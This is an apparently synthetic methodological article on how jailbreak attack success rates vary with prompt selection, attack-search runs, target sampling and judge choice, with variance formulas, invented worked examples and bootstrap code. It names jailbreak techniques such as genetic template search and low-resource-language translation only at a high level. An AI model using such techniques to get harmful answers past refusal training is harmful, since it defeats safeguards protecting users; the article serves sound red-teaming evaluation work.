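# Sources of uncertainty in adversarial attack evaluations and how to report them separately

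## What an attack success rate measures and where chance enters it

Developers train large language models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. To measure how well a model resists jailbreaks, evaluators run an attack against it over a set of harmful requests and have a judge label each response harmful or not. The attack success rate is the share of responses labelled harmful. Researchers use it to rank attacks and compare defences, and it informs decisions about whether to deploy a model.

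When a published attack success rate has an error bar at all, the bar usually shows only how much the rate might change with a different set of requests. It doesn't include the variation from running the same attack again or having a different judge score the same responses. Either of these can change the rate by more than the full width of the bar.

### One prompt, from request to verdict

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, put together 100 requests for testing jailbreaks, and one of them asks for a phishing email. A request like this, as it stands in the test set before any attack alters it, is a prompt. (Many papers also use the word for the altered text that reaches the model, which causes confusion.)

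People choose the prompts and could have chosen others. Chao and colleagues wrote 55 of theirs and took the other 45 from existing datasets. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) first tried about 12,000 prompts on 12 models. They kept those that drew an unsafe response from at least two models and ranked them by how many models had answered safely. Two reviewers then picked 24 prompts for each of 11 hazards from the top 75. Other screening models or reviewers would have produced a different set of 264 prompts.

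The attack then rewrites the prompt. Some attacks do this in a fixed way, for instance by encoding the text, and give the same result every time. A genetic attack search instead keeps a population of candidate texts and improves them by scoring, selection, recombination and random change. A run is one complete execution of the search from a fresh random start. Two runs with identical settings can finish with quite different texts, and the resulting difference in success rate is run-to-run variation. This variation depends a good deal on whether the search works on each prompt separately or evolves templates that all the prompts share, because with shared templates one lucky run raises the success rate across the whole test set.

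*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) provides some evidence on the size of this effect for other kinds of attack. It tested four non-genetic attacks that depend on random sampling, using five random seeds for each. (A seed is the number that starts a random number generator.) For most combinations of attack, target and judge, the success rate varied by at most 20 percentage points between seeds, and in the worst case it varied by 50. The paper attributes part of this variation to a test set of 10 prompts, where changing one verdict changes the rate by 10 points. However, its appendix gives the number of prompts as 1,000, so it is hard to know how much to rely on the 50-point figure.

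The rewritten text goes to the model under attack, called the target model, which generates a response by drawing one word fragment after another from a probability distribution. Raising the temperature setting makes less likely fragments more likely to be drawn, and at temperature 0 the model should always take the most likely one. In practice, responses to the same text can still differ at temperature 0. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless questions to two commercial models at this setting, ten times each. The outputs were identical 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

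Differences in wording between responses to the same request sometimes change the verdict. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests, without any attack, to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each temperature. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 5 to 12% of the requests received more than one label across the five seeds at temperature 0, and 12 to 24% did at temperature 1. The models refused most of these requests. Attacked prompts may be closer to the boundary between refusal and compliance and change label more often, though Larsen did not test any.

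Finally, a person, a classifier or another language model acts as the judge, reading the response and labeling it harmful or harmless. A classifier can be as crude as a search for refusal phrases. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* how much the success rate can depend on the choice of judge. One of their attacks translates requests into languages with little training data. Over 150 pairings of a request with a target model, a search for refusal phrases counted 144 successes (96.0%), while a language model using a published scoring guide counted 4 (2.7%). When they read 50 final responses from one target, they found that 31 just translated the request back into English, which is neither a refusal nor any help. The 93.3-point gap between the two rates is between-judge variation.

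A judge can also label the same text differently on repeated calls. Larsen found 154 requests to which one model had given five byte-identical responses. In 9 of these cases, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, did not give all five the same label. The target model cannot explain this repeat-call variation, because the text was the same each time.

### From verdicts to a rate

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the attack, the target model and the judge as functions, and their notation extends easily to several runs and judges. Let $P_i$ be prompt number $i$ out of $n$, $\tau_r$ the rewriting that run $r$ produced, $L$ the target model and $J_j$ judge number $j$. The verdict is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise:

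$$Y_{irj} = J_j\big(L(\tau_r(P_i)),\,P_i\big)$$

The attack success rate for run $r$ under judge $j$ is the average verdict over the prompts:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{rj} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_{irj}$$

Papers usually print the rate without the subscripts $r$ and $j$. It depends on a particular run and a particular judge all the same.

Several other quantities are also called attack success rate. Maple and colleagues divide harmful responses by all responses, which gives the same result if each prompt gets one response. Nguyen and colleagues count a prompt as a success if any of up to $K$ responses is judged harmful, while Monteuuis and colleagues require all $k$ repeated verdicts to be harmful. These rules can produce very different rates. If each attempt on a prompt independently has a 50% chance of a harmful verdict, then over ten attempts the "any" rule counts the prompt as a success 99.9%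 of the time and an "all" rule does so 0.1% of the time.

More attempts also raise the rate under the "any" rule, even when the attack itself hasn't improved. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that when $p$ is 1%, 90 attempts give about a 60% chance of at least one success.

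Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a published comparison that reported success rates of 89% for one attack and 31% for another. The first attack had 392 responses per prompt to choose from, and the second had one. Narrower error bars would not have made the comparison fair. An evaluator therefore has to define the target quantity before computing anything. This is the exact rate to be estimated, including how many attempts count, what stays fixed and what can vary by chance.

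Benchmark builders have not agreed on which sources of variation to include. For models run locally, Chao and colleagues' list for JailbreakBench includes only GPU arithmetic, whose effect they call usually negligible. Querying some models through a hosting company instead of running them locally shifted success rates by at most 1 to 3%. The list also includes the use of GPT-4 as a judge, because GPT-4's output varies even with a fixed seed. The list leaves out variation from rerunning the attack search.

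That omission fits the benchmark's design, since it archives the texts an attack produced and others can rescore them. But PAIR, one of its four baseline attacks, uses a language model at temperature 1 to write the attack texts, so a new run would produce new ones. The 69% that Chao and colleagues report for PAIR against the model Vicuna is the success rate of the archived texts. Maple and colleagues take a broader view, holding that every element of the pipeline adds variance, including the human annotators whose labels calibrate the judge and even the grading procedure.

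### An invented example

The numbers below are invented. An evaluator runs a genetic attack search five times on the same 100 prompts. Each run evolves templates that all the prompts share. The target model gives one response per prompt in each run, for 500 responses in all. Judges A, B and C each score every response.

| Attack success rate, invented data | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean |
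|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 30% | 52% | 41% | 58% | 39% | 44% |
| Judge B | – | – | – | – | – | 31% |
| Judge C | – | – | – | – | – | 53% |

Under judge A, the attack success rate differs by up to 28 points between runs with the same prompts, settings and target model. The example gives only the means for judges B and C. The three judges' means differ by up to 22 points on identical responses.

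### Random variation and systematic error

The standard error estimates how much the attack success rate would vary if an evaluator repeated the evaluation many times. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method whose ranges would contain the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repetitions. When the rate is well away from 0% and 100%, the interval extends roughly two standard errors to either side of the measured rate.

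The standard error depends on what changes when the evaluation is "repeated". The usual formula for a rate $p$ over $n$ prompts, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, assumes that each repeat uses new prompts and keeps everything else fixed. The bootstrap interval over prompts, which redraws the prompts by computer, makes the same assumption. The formula gives 4.6 points for run 1, with an interval from about 21 to 39%, and 4.9 points for run 4, with an interval from about 48 to 68%. The two intervals do not overlap, though both describe the same attack on the same model. Both calculations are correct, but each interval describes the templates from one run and would mislead a reader who took it to describe the attack in general.

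Averaging reduces random variation only when you average over its source. With 10,000 prompts and the same two rates, the intervals would narrow to about 29–31% and 57–59%. They would look far more precise but still wouldn't overlap, because all the prompts in a run share the same chance effects, and adding prompts doesn't average those out. Averaging over more runs would reduce that variation. For independent draws, the standard error falls with the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many draws.

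Adding prompts or runs does not reduce systematic error. If a judge wrongly counts one harmless response in ten as a successful attack, a model that refuses everything will score about 10%, whether the test has a hundred prompts or a million. Chouldechova and colleagues make the same distinction in terms from measurement theory. They treat sampling variation as a matter of reliability and systematic mismeasurement as a matter of validity, and are mostly concerned with validity.

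Prompts can also be a source of systematic error. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten "political activities" prompts from an earlier study, all meant to violate providers' usage policies. They judged that under OpenAI's policy, answering one would be a clear violation, answering seven would be borderline, and answering the other two would break no rule. Answers to those two still raise the attack success rate.

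### Drawn and chosen factors

Whether a difference counts as random variation depends partly on the question being asked. Mobility Engineering's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* gives a simple example from defence testing, where a system performs somewhat better on some days than on others. The particular days are of no interest, so analysts treat them as random draws from all possible days, which lets the results generalize beyond the few days of testing. A factor of this kind is drawn, while a factor is chosen if the evaluator wants to know about its particular values, as when a buyer compares two named models.

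Runs of a genetic search are the clearest example of a randomly drawn factor in an attack evaluation. Run 4 in the example matters only as a sample of the runs that other random numbers would have produced. The target model, by contrast, is chosen, and the attack's settings usually are too. Maple and colleagues, for instance, tried various configurations of each attack on about 15 development prompts and kept those with the highest success rates. Their results describe attacks at tuned settings, so an interval that treated the settings as random draws would make little sense.

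Prompts are harder to handle because evaluators nearly always pick them by hand and then compute an error bar as if they had drawn them at random. Maple and colleagues state that their prompts are not a random sample of each hazard. The error bar can still be a rough guide to what a similar selection process might have produced, but that is an assumption the data cannot confirm. An evaluator who cares only about these 100 requests can treat them as fixed. The result then has no uncertainty from the choice of prompts, but it still varies with runs, sampling and repeated judge calls.

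The meaning of the attack success rate depends on whether the judges are treated as a fixed standard or as a sample. If judge A is the chosen standard, any tendency towards harsh or lenient verdicts is a fixed part of the rate, and averaging will not remove it. If judges A, B and C represent a wider population of reasonable judges, the differences between them are random variation, and adding judges brings the mean rate closer to the population average, though that average may also be wrong. Three judges also provide little information about a population.

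Statistical models can include both kinds of factor at once. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, uses such models to split the variance in AI benchmark results into components.

### How rarely papers test their rates

Little of this has reached the jailbreak literature. In *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 40 papers that evaluate jailbreaks by their success rate, published from 2022 to 2025, with 24 from 2024. They looked for statistical tests of how sensitive the rate is to changes in the prompt, and listed statistics from four papers (10%). One of the four used its tests to study privacy leakage, and another measured agreement between annotators. They concede that a rigorous count should drop both, which leaves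 two papers (5%).

Even 5% is generous. By the survey's description, the two remaining papers report precision and recall, which measure how well a classifier's labels match reference labels. These do not measure how far a success rate would move with new prompts or a new run, so on a strict reading none of the 40 papers tested its rate for this variation. Machado and colleagues compiled the list of 40, so the percentage describes that list and is at best a rough indication for the field.

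Papers from 2026 vary in how they treat statistical uncertainty. Monteuuis and colleagues give 95% intervals for all their rates. Nguyen and colleagues use 50 requests per target model and state that they do not claim statistical significance for the differences they report.

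## Planning the evaluation so that the sources can be told apart

An evaluator can measure a source of variation only if that source varied in the data. If an evaluation uses one run and one judge, no later analysis of the data can show how much a new run or judge would have changed the attack success rate. Planning starts with choosing the quantity to estimate, because that determines which sources matter.

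### Choosing the target quantity

In run 1 of the invented example, judge A labelled 30 of 100 responses harmful. The 30% figure describes those verdicts exactly, so it needs no error bar. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish such descriptive statements from inferential claims, which generalize beyond the attacks actually run. The error bar on an inferential claim depends on how far the claim generalizes.

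Some claims are only about the prompts tested. A developer who reruns the same 100 requests on every new version of a model may care only about those requests, while most readers of a safety report want to know about similar requests. For ordinary benchmarks, Keller and colleagues distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is its performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set.

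Nearly the same average can estimate either benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy, but the uncertainty differs. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of this work, illustrates the difference on a benchmark of science questions. The usual standard error gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy, but its intervals are too wide for benchmark accuracy because the questions are fixed. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

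NIST's distinction concerns questions only. An attack evaluation needs a similar decision about runs. If the templates from run 1 have leaked, a developer may want to know how well those particular templates work on other requests, and then run 1 is the right target. If the worry is an attacker who might start the search tomorrow, the target is the average over all the runs that the search could produce. (An attacker who can afford five runs would keep the best templates, and the mean of 44% doesn't estimate that attacker's success rate.)

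For judges, the choice is between the rate under judge A and the average rate over competent judges. In Chouldechova and colleagues' framework, a threat model includes a success criterion that defines which responses count as undesirable. Any judge is an imperfect stand-in for that criterion, so neither rate is quite what people want to know.

### Why the data should be crossed

Data are crossed when the evaluator attacks every prompt in every run and every judge scores every response. The invented example is crossed, so its 100 prompts, 5 runs and 3 judges give 1,500 verdicts.

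Evaluations commonly use one run and one judge. The run's luck and the judge's strictness both affect the average, but a bootstrap over prompts can't capture the uncertainty from either, because it uses only differences between prompts. With only one run and one judge, the evaluator can't estimate how much the results would vary across runs or judges.

If judge A scores only run 1 and judge B scores only run 2, the evaluator can't tell whether a gap between the two attack success rates comes from the runs, the judges or both. When both judges score both runs, the evaluator can compare the runs under the same judge and the judges on the same responses.

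Crossing still leaves some sources mixed together. With one response per prompt in each run, an unlucky draw from the target model looks the same as a poor match between the template and the prompt. To separate them, the evaluator can resend some of the saved attack texts to the target model without repeating the search. The evaluator also needs to call a judge repeatedly on the same response to separate its random inconsistency from its particular bias toward or against that response. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, collected three scores from each judge on every answer for this reason.

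### The variance of the mean

The verdict on prompt $i$ in run $r$ under judge $j$ can be written as a sum:

$$Y_{irj} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_r + \gamma_j + (\alpha\beta)_{ir} + (\alpha\gamma)_{ij} + (\beta\gamma)_{rj} + \varepsilon_{irj}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rate over all the prompts, runs and judges that the evaluator wants to cover. The term $\alpha_i$ is positive for a prompt that is easier to attack than average, $\beta_r$ for a run that happens to succeed more often, and $\gamma_j$ for a judge that labels more responses harmful. The terms in brackets are interactions. A run whose templates work well on fraud prompts and badly on weapons prompts has a prompt-by-run interaction, and a judge that is strict about medical advice and lenient about insults has a prompt-by-judge interaction. A run-by-judge interaction arises when one run's templates produce a style of answer that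 one judge tends to mark as harmful. The residual $\varepsilon_{irj}$ is everything else.

Now average the verdicts over $N$ prompts, $S$ runs and $K$ judges. (The letter $K$ counts judges from here on, not attempts.) The mean contains the average of $N$ prompt effects, the average of $S$ run effects, and so on. The average of $m$ independent draws has the variance of one draw divided by $m$. If the effects are independent of one another, their variances add:

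$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{\sigma^2_P}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_R}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2_J}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2_{PR}}{NS} + \frac{\sigma^2_{PJ}}{NK} + \frac{\sigma^2_{RJ}}{SK} + \frac{\sigma^2_\varepsilon}{NSK}$$

Adding prompts shrinks every variance term that is divided by $N$, the number of prompts, but doesn't change the run, judge and run-by-judge terms. Adding runs shrinks the run term and the three other terms that involve runs. Adding judges likewise shrinks the judge term and the three other terms that involve judges. The standard error is the square root of the sum of all the terms.

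The table gives invented variances for single verdicts, chosen to fit the example. They add up to 0.243, close to $p(1-p)$, the variance of any yes-or-no verdict with a mean of 43%.

| Source | Invented variance | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 0.080 | $N$ |
| Runs | 0.010 | $S$ |
| Judges | 0.012 | $K$ |
| Prompt by run | 0.050 | $NS$ |
| Prompt by judge | 0.020 | $NK$ |
| Run by judge | 0.001 | $SK$ |
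| Residual | 0.070 | $NSK$ |

Runs account for only about 4% of the variance of a single verdict, and judges for about 5%. Averaging over 100 prompts, with one run and one judge, reduces the prompt term to 0.0008 but leaves the run and judge terms at 0.010 and 0.012, so those two terms make up almost 90% of the variance of the mean.

The target quantity determines which variance terms count. A term drops out if every factor in it is fixed, so fixing the judge removes $\sigma^2_J/K$ but keeps the prompt-by-judge term, because judge A's prompt-specific biases would still vary across new prompts. For the 30% from run 1's 100 verdicts, the invented variances give a standard error of 4.7 points if the claim is about run 1's templates under judge A on prompts like these, close to the 4.6 points from the usual formula. The standard error rises to 11.5 points if the claim is about the search in general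 under judge A, and to 15.9 points if it also covers other competent judges.

When prompts share templates, chance variation between runs is part of $\sigma^2_R$, and only adding runs reduces its effect on the estimate. When the search restarts for each prompt with its own random numbers, this variation is part of $\sigma^2_{PR}$ instead, and adding either runs or prompts reduces its effect.

### A pilot, then a projection

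To use the formula, an evaluator needs estimates of the seven variances. Generalizability theory, a branch of educational and psychological measurement, provides a two-step procedure for estimating them. *Beyond classical metrics* (Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure for researchers who record brain waves and heart rates. Their trials, tasks and sessions correspond to the prompts, runs and judges here.

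The first step, the generalizability study, estimates how much each source contributes to the variance. For an attack evaluation, it would be a small crossed pilot. The second step, the decision study, uses those estimates in the variance formula to calculate the precision of designs that nobody has run yet. Before this second step, Rocha and colleagues have researchers state which conditions they want to generalize over, which is the same as choosing the target quantity.

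Suppose the 1,500 invented verdicts are the pilot. The five rates under judge A have a variance of 0.0122 around their mean. Some of that variance would appear even if every run had the same underlying rate, because the prompt-by-run and residual effects don't average out completely over 100 prompts. They contribute (0.050 + 0.070)/100, or 0.0012, which leaves 0.011 for differences between runs under this judge. In practice, all the variances can be estimated together by fitting a mixed model to all the verdicts.

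The projection then looks like this, with standard errors in percentage points:

| Prompts | Runs | Judge A as fixed standard | One judge, drawn from many | Three judges, drawn from many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 11.5 | 15.9 | 12.6 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10.6 | 15.2 | 12.0 |
| 100 | 5 | 5.9 | 12.4 | 8.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.7 | 11.9 | 7.7 |

Ten times as many prompts lowers the standard error by less than a point. Five runs cut it by about half if judge A is the standard, but by less than a quarter if judge A merely stands for judges in general, because the judge term then dominates. (These totals are for choosing a design. Whether to print one total error bar in the results is a separate decision.)

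The best design depends on how much results vary within and between questions, which the average score doesn't show. In an example from NIST's summary, the tested models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of questions, one about simple data tables and one about whether an argument is logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but the table questions differed more from one another. An evaluator would therefore gain more from adding questions to the table set and from repeating questions in the logic set.

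Pilot studies give poor estimates of some variances. The three invented judges have average rates of 44, 31 and 53%, with a standard deviation of 11 points. If judges' average rates follow a bell curve, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 6 to 70 points, although the standard deviation of a rate confined to 0–100% can't exceed 50 points. When an evaluator has few judges, it is better to treat them as fixed and report each judge's rate.

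### What to pay for and what to store

Repeating an attack run can take far more computation than having another judge score its final responses. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) ran a separate genetic search for each of the 100 JailbreakBench prompts, with 24 candidate texts in each of 30 generations, or up to 720 candidates per prompt and 72,000 per run. Having another judge score the final responses takes 100 calls. An evaluator should therefore decide on the number of runs first, then have as many judges as the budget allows score every response.

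This requires saving the responses because, as Nguyen and colleagues note, evaluators can be compared on equal terms only if they score the same ones. Saving the random seed and the attack text does not guarantee that the responses can be reproduced. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent 700 saved attack texts through the same pipelines again, always choosing the most likely next word fragment, 6.3% of the responses differed from the originals. They trace this to near-ties between fragments, which the computer's arithmetic resolves differently depending on which requests it processes together.

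Storing seeds also makes it possible to check that each run uses new random numbers, which it must do to count as a new draw. In an earlier version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, some searches shared a random stream and could repeat one another. They now check that no two runs share a seed and that at most 2% of the final texts coincide.

Each verdict also needs its own record, with the judge's version, its instructions and the identifier of the call. In Anand's project, the service that passed requests to the judges was returning stored answers, so 99.8% of the repeated calls initially came back byte-identical. Repeat-call variation would have looked like zero, and the problem was detectable only from the call identifiers. Some judges in the same project silently returned empty answers because their length limit was too low. An evaluator who codes an empty answer as "harmless" lowers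 the success rate without noticing.

If judge A guides the search or decides when it stops, using judge B instead would have led to different responses, which rescoring can't recover. Scoring the stored responses with B shows only how B rates an attack tuned to A. Alotaibi and Ahmed avoid this problem by keeping their judge out of the search.

### How large the components are on judged benchmarks

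Several studies from 2026 have estimated these variances on benchmarks scored by language models, though without attacks. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, calls the combined uncertainty "total evaluation error". The safety part of the study uses 36 demonstration prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark from MLCommons, which also produced the jailbreak benchmark of Maple and colleagues. Four models answered each prompt, and three judge models scored 141 of the 144 answers under several wordings of the instructions.

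Differences between the three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the mean score. The items within each hazard category contributed 20.8%, disagreement between judges about particular items 16.7%, and differences in how the wording affected each judge 12.4%. The three judge-related terms together made up 73%, and this share stayed between 68% and 83% when any one judge was left out. The wording by itself contributed less than 0.5%.

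In the safety application and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than Messing's corrected ones, so the corrected error bars were about two to three times as wide.

Messing then projected the precision and cost of 360 designs for the safety benchmark. The starting point was 141 items with one judge and one wording:

| Design | Change in standard error | Cost |
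|---|---|---|
| Fewer items, more judges | 9% lower | Same |
| 141 items, 3 wordings, 3 judges | 49% lower | 9 times |
| 141 items, 5 wordings, 3 judges, 8 repeats | A further 5% lower | 120 times |

A modest number of extra calls provides most of the gain, and the eight repeats add almost nothing. This is because the formula already divides the repeat-call noise by the number of items.

Messing tested interval coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, on another dataset of 4,676 pairs of chatbot answers from the website Chatbot Arena. The true value was the average over three judges and five wordings, and coverage should have been 95%. Intervals from a single judge and wording had reasonable coverage with 100 pairs but only 78% with 2,000, because adding data narrowed the interval around that one judge's average instead of the average over all judges and wordings. Messing's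 own intervals kept at least 95% coverage, but they allow for judges outside the panel, so for a fixed panel they are wider than necessary and cover 99 to 100%.

The 43.8% applies to these three judges, and the 141 items come from 36 prompts, so they are less varied than they sound. MLCommons also funded Messing's salary for the work. But a study with different benchmarks and judges reached the same conclusion about which source of uncertainty dominates. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer each of the 80 questions in MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, ten times. The same five models then judged all the answers on a 10-point scale.

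For single scores, differences between questions were mostly larger than differences between judges. In the scores of GPT-5.2, the variance was 0.634 between questions and 0.339 between judges. But the benchmark score is an average over 80 questions, which reduces the questions' contribution to its variance to 0.008, while the contribution of a single judge stays at 0.339. With one answer per question and one judge, the judge accounted for more than 94% of the variance of the benchmark score for all five models.

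Zhu and colleagues also give the formula for a finite panel. If the target is the average over a panel of $K_{\text{tot}}$ judges and the evaluator uses $K$ of them, the judge term becomes

$$\frac{\sigma^2_J}{K}\cdot\frac{K_{\text{tot}}-K}{K_{\text{tot}}-1}$$

It reaches zero when the whole panel scores everything. Any bias that the whole panel shares remains in the average.

One proposal reaches the same target with fewer judge calls by having the judges take turns, so that each answer gets only one verdict. Each judge's general leniency then cancels out of the average. With five verdicts per question, the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice in 20% of simulated evaluations, compared with 51% when one randomly chosen judge did all the scoring. However, judge calls use only a small share of the resources in a genetic attack evaluation, so the method saves little there.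 It also doesn't produce crossed data, so an evaluator can't see whether judges disagree about the same response.

When one judge scores two models, its general leniency cancels out of the difference between their scores, but any bias toward one of them does not. Anand measured this effect on 350,000 scores, using a reliability figure that is 1 when differences in score reflect only real differences between models. With a single judge drawn from a panel of nine, the figure could not exceed 0.600, however many MT-Bench questions were used. With the six current models as the panel, the limit rose to 0.798, and on the three other question sets it was between 0.829 and 0.929. When judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, the limit was 0.986. Any panel has such a limit, but its value depends on the judges and the scoring format.

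### How far this carries over to attacks

The variance formula applies to attack evaluations unchanged, because it depends only on how many independent draws each average contains, but the sizes of the variances may differ. The benchmarks above involve no attack search, so they can't provide a value for $\sigma^2_R$. Their responses may also be easier to judge than attacked ones. In Messing's safety data, 94% of the responses were safe, most of them unambiguously, and the judges disagreed mainly about the rest. An attack that works half the time could produce many more borderline answers. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that picking the best of many responses can amplify a judge's false alarms.

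Alotaibi and Ahmed provide the closest adversarial evidence. They ran their genetic search against the model Vicuna three times, and about 74% of attempts succeeded when no safeguard was in place. They measured how well two runs agreed on which prompts succeeded, using a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The average between runs was 0.620. When the same judge labelled identical responses twice, by majority vote over several calls, the correlation was 0.926. For individual prompts, randomness in the search therefore affected the results much more than the judge's inconsistency did.

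Their searches were separate for each prompt, so much of this luck averages out in the overall rate, which wouldn't happen with shared templates. The correlation shows how unstable the list of broken prompts is, but the overall rate may be much steadier.

They also fitted a model to all the results, with and without safeguards, and found that differences between prompts accounted for 69% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded. This is compatible with the small item share in Messing's study, because the 69% refers to single attempts and Messing's percentages refer to an average in which the item term has already shrunk. Alotaibi and Ahmed's model has no term for differences between judges, although two judges showed only fair to moderate agreement on a sample of the responses.

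The figures changed when the target model was Llama 2, which refuses more readily. The same search succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 prompts, the share due to prompts fell to 50%, and the correlation between runs became unstable. It was 0.504 between the first two runs, but the third run's correlations with them were only 0.237 and 0.171. This lowered the average to 0.304 and overturned a conclusion about the safeguards that two runs had seemed to support. A pilot should therefore use the target model of the full study and include at least three runs, the same minimum that Monteuuis and colleagues advise for averaging attack success rates over seeds.

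## Computing a bootstrap interval over prompts and stating what it covers

The usual error bar on an attack success rate follows an approach that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) set out for language model evaluations in general. Miller treated the questions in a test as random draws from an infinite, unseen population of similar questions. The score then estimates the model's average over that population, and the error bar shows how much the estimate might change with another draw of questions. Miller recommended reporting a standard error beside every score, which few evaluations did at the time.

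In attack evaluations, the questions are prompts. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on the memory of AI agents, computes its intervals by resampling its test cases 10,000 times. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, uses a formula that treats the prompts as independent.

Miller considered the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many questions, because the standard error formula gives nearly the same result. The bootstrap is more useful when the formula is harder to apply, for example when prompts come in related groups, when categories have different weights, or when the evaluation counts the best of several attempts.

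### The procedure

1. Make a table with one row per prompt. Each row holds the verdict from one run and one judge, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless.
2. Draw as many rows as the table has, at random and with replacement. With 100 prompts, some appear two or three times, and on average 37 don't appear at all.
3. Compute the success rate of the drawn rows.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times and keep every rate.
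5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these rates as the ends of the 95% interval.

This is the percentile bootstrap. In Python, with the verdicts in an array `y`, it takes a few lines:

```python
import numpy as np
rng = np.random.default_rng(1)
rates = [rng.choice(y, size=len(y)).mean() for _ in range(10_000)]
low, high = np.percentile(rates, [2.5, 97.5])
```

More redraws make the interval's two ends steadier, but they add no information about the target model and don't systematically narrow the interval. In simulations in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026), the width settled after about 300 redraws.

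Run 1 of the invented example has 30 harmful verdicts under judge A. One redraw might contain 27 harmful verdicts and the next 34, and the middle 95% of the redrawn rates range from about 21 to 39%. Run 4 has 58 harmful verdicts, and the same procedure gives an interval of about 48 to 68%. As with the usual formula, the two intervals don't overlap. Run 4's rate is about six of run 1's standard errors above run 1's rate, so a reader who had only run 1's interval would think a rate of 58% practically impossible.

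### What the width contains

When each prompt has a single yes-or-no verdict, the number of harmful verdicts in a redraw follows a binomial distribution, here with 100 draws and a 30% chance that each is harmful. The interval therefore depends only on the number of harmful verdicts and the number of prompts, so every evaluation with 30 harmful verdicts out of 100 gets an interval of 21 to 39%, whether rerunning the search would give 31% or 58%.

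The bootstrap interval doesn't depend on why verdicts differ between prompts. Suppose the attack succeeds on 30 of 100 prompts. The interval is the same whether those 30 prompts always succeed and the other 70 never do, or every prompt succeeds 30% of the time. In the first case, sending the same attack texts to the target model again would give exactly 30%, and all the uncertainty comes from which prompts are in the set. In the second case, the prompts don't differ, and the rate would vary between repeats on the same prompts with a standard deviation of about 4.6 points.

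Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these two sources data noise and prediction noise. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise from the different answers that a model gives to the same question. If prompt $i$ succeeds with probability $q_i$, and the average of these probabilities is $\bar q$, the variance of a single verdict splits as follows:

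$$\bar q(1-\bar q)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(q_i)}_{\text{data noise}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{E}\big[q_i(1-q_i)\big]}_{\text{prediction noise}}$$

The total on the left side sets the width of the interval, regardless of how the right side splits it between data noise and prediction noise. When Wang compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, data noise was larger at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise was larger at 0.8, but the total was similar.

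Setting the temperature to 0 therefore doesn't make the success rate more precise. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test on which the model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The variance is 1/12 between questions and 1/6 from sampling. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more likely answer, which removes the sampling variance but raises the variance between questions to 1/4, the sum of the two. This is a disadvantage because an evaluator can average out sampling noise by collecting several answers per question, but can't reduce the variance between questions that way. Always choosing the most likely token is nonetheless the dominant setup in attack research, according to Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*.

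The interval thus includes any noise from the search, the target model or the judge that strikes each prompt independently. It leaves out whatever shifts all the prompts together. The sum of effects from the planning stage shows why. With one run and one judge, subtracting the average verdict from the verdict on prompt $i$ leaves

$$Y_i-\bar Y=(\alpha_i-\bar\alpha)+\big[(\alpha\beta)_i-\overline{(\alpha\beta)}\big]+\big[(\alpha\gamma)_i-\overline{(\alpha\gamma)}\big]+(\varepsilon_i-\bar\varepsilon)$$

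The run effect, the judge's general strictness and the interaction between the two are the same in every row, so they cancel. (A shared shift does change the width slightly, from 18 points for run 1 to 20 for run 4, but only because yes-or-no verdicts vary more when the rate is near 50%.)

A bootstrap over prompts includes some search noise because the prompt-by-run interaction makes rows differ. With the invented variances, this interaction accounts for 23% of the interval's squared standard error.

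The opposite mistake, assuming that the interval contains all the search noise, is more common and more harmful. In the invented example, the search contributes 0.0115 to the variance of one run's rate under judge A. Only 0.0005 of this, about 4%, differs from prompt to prompt and enters the interval. The other 96% comes from luck common to all 100 prompts, because they share templates.

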